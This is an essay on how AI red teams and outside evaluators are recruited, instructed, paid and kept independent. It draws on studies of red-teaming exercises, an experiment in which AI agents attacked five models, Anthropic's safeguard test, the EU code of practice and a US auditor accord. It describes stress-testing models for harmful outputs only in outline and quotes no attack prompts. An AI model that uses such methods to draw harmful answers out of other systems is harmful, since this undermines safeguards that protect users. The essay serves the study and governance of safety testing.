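Separate grading seems worth the extra work when the grade affects pay, a release or a published result. The finder should be able to explain her report and appeal a rejection, and the developer should record the finder's view of how serious the fault is alongside the grader's. In a quick internal search meant only to fix faults, the engineer who repairs a fault can also confirm it.

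### How developers have formed red teams

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Developers used hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at a public event, and language models that tested other models. The crowds worked under time limits and typically focused on areas where failures were easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. Experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. The testing models relied on existing collections of offensive text, which covered only some kinds of harm.

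Feffer and colleagues concluded that the choice of team and its resources can bias which risks a red team investigates. The cases can't separate the two influences, because experts usually had more time as well as more knowledge. A crowd with a month to work might have tried the harder areas too. The six cases also came from public reports, only half of which gave examples of the harmful behaviour the teams found.

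Their paper ends with a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise. Several concern the panel, such as why the organiser included or excluded people, how many members are outsiders, what the panel might overlook and what its members gain by taking part. These are better questions than "Is the panel diverse?", because a panel can be diverse in age and sex and still consist entirely of programmers. However, earlier research cited in *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that red-teamers' backgrounds do influence which risks they uncover.

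Anthropic screened applicants for a later test of its safeguards, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It invited 405 people, most of whom had responded to a public announcement. Its model Claude 3 Opus scored these applicants from 1 to 5 on effort, skill and ethics. Participants could earn up to $15,000, depending on their success.

A public announcement should improve coverage because it reaches people the developer's staff would never have thought of. Paying for success gives everyone a reason to search hard, whatever they think of the company. The usefulness of the scores is harder to assess. A model can score only what applicants submit, so it may favour people who describe themselves well, and a dishonest applicant can easily write an ethical-sounding answer. Scoring applicants separately also doesn't reveal whether two of them would find the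 same things, though this matters less with 405 people than with a panel of five.

Careful recruitment achieves little if the organisation ignores what red-teamers report. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, including company employees, contractors and university researchers. They found that organisations marginalised vulnerable red-teamers and often noticed subtler risks to vulnerable users only after releasing a product. They blame organisational resistance and inertia, among other causes, and recommend user research and red-teaming throughout development.

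The participants in Ren and colleagues' study were between 20 and 35 years old, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Some were recruited through other participants, so the group may not represent the profession. But a real panel with the same profile would have nobody who had used a medical chatbot as a 75-year-old with failing eyesight.

### How instructions limit a search

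The people who write a red team's instructions also influence what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The instructions differed in thirteen respects, including how narrowly they specified the risk, whether they defined harm, and how much time they allowed (from half an hour to two weeks).

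The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and adapted each to three areas of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. AI agents followed each version to make 100 attempts against each of five models, or 22,500 attempts in all. Another model judged whether each attempt produced a harmful answer.

Agents succeeded in 21.7% of attempts when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Naming a more specific harm reduced the success rate in two of the three areas and raised it in the third. The area of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as the choice of model to test (1.31).

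Feffer and colleagues conclude that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their experiment supports this less directly than it appears to. A success rate measures how often attempts work, not how many different failures they reveal, so an agent that produced the same failure on every attempt would score 100%. Success rates may also differ between areas of harm because developers protect some areas better than others, regardless of how the instructions are worded. The results for examples and definitions come from comparing only five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. No people took part, so the size of any effect on human red-teamers is unknown.

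The conclusion is still plausible because people with limited time will mostly look for the failures that the instructions mention. If the instructions mention only wrong diagnoses, a clean report isn't evidence that the model protects privacy. A developer should publish the instructions with the results, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, or describe them if the exact text could help someone misuse a model. It could also reserve perhaps a fifth of the panel's time for failures that the instructions don't mention.

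### Who selects, pays and can silence the panel?

A developer that chooses its own red team can produce a reassuring report without telling anyone to lie, by picking people who are unlikely to find much or by restricting what they may test. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. This gives evaluators who need future access a reason to be lenient.

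*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes minimum conditions for outside evaluators who work inside a developer. They should have full editorial control over what they report. They should also disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and refuse payments that depend on the outcome. Legal protection for testing within an agreed scope would give them less reason to soften their conclusions.

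Bug bounties pay only for success, but they are largely compatible with the rule on payments because they reward finding problems, not judging a system. A bounty rewards a finder for reporting a problem that someone else will check, whereas a bonus for a favourable report rewards an evaluator for missing problems. Graders should get a fixed fee whatever they decide. Even then, they will be hoping for the next contract, and forensic experts tilted their scores after little more than a short meeting with the side that had supposedly hired them. It would be safer for an outside body to select the evaluators and for the developer only to pay them.

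Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave too few experts to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a public register of conflicts, a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on selling other services to that company. But it would allow exceptions if the auditor justifies and discloses them, because the pool of experts is small and many hold shares in leading AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise considers it impractical and undesirable to ban everyone with past connections to a developer. A former employee may know where a model is weak. If she still owns shares, she could help search for flaws, but other people should grade the findings and write the conclusion.

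*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) holds that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts of interest, while political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. It calls for research on what sways evaluators and recommends letting them report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result. Without that option, a developer could withhold a version of the model and claim a pass when the panel found nothing wrong with the rest.

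Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a dangerous failure could help people exploit it. A contract can let the developer delay publishing those details while leaving the panel free to say that the failure exists, how serious it is and whether the developer has fixed it. If the developer can also block that statement, readers can't tell whether a panel that reports no serious failures found none or wasn't allowed to report them.

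### What the EU code asks of outside evaluators

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the page *AI Act Documents*, commit to having independent external evaluators test for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential commercial information if they need to see it.

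The appendix on evaluations lists a relevant doctorate, a published and widely used testing method, and three years of work in the field as examples of suitable qualifications for team members. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about twice the longest period in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Evaluators should also get suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, to versions with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse their test runs without their permission, which makes it harder for the developer to follow the testing and prepare for the result.

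None of the listed qualifications concerns an evaluator's interests, so protection against evaluators with a stake in the outcome depends on how strictly the developer and the regulator apply the word "independent". A developer can also go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it searches early and fails to appoint anyone qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption for a failed search is a sensible response to a shortage of experts, but it gives a developer that wants no outsiders a reason to set demanding qualifications and offer unattractive terms.

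### What the American auditors must show

Six American companies have accepted a much vaguer commitment. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls work and report to an independent board committee.

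The companies later agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. None of the dated commitments that Stan lists fills this gap. A company could apparently hire an auditor that had helped design its controls, or request an audit too narrow to cover the main risks.

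Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who qualifies could bring it business. Her stake may explain why she looked for this gap, but anyone can check her claim against the two-page accord. Her stake is a reason for more caution about her proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Accreditation may keep out incompetent auditors, but it could also exclude small research groups that are good at finding failures and have never audited a company.

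An auditor should not replace a red team. A 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues cites Wood and Duggan's warning that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people may share less about possible weaknesses if they treat it as one. An engineer might show a red-teamer where a system is fragile but hesitate to tell an auditor who reports to the board. The auditor could instead examine how the company ran its red team, including whom it turned away, what the instructions left out and which reports the graders rejected.
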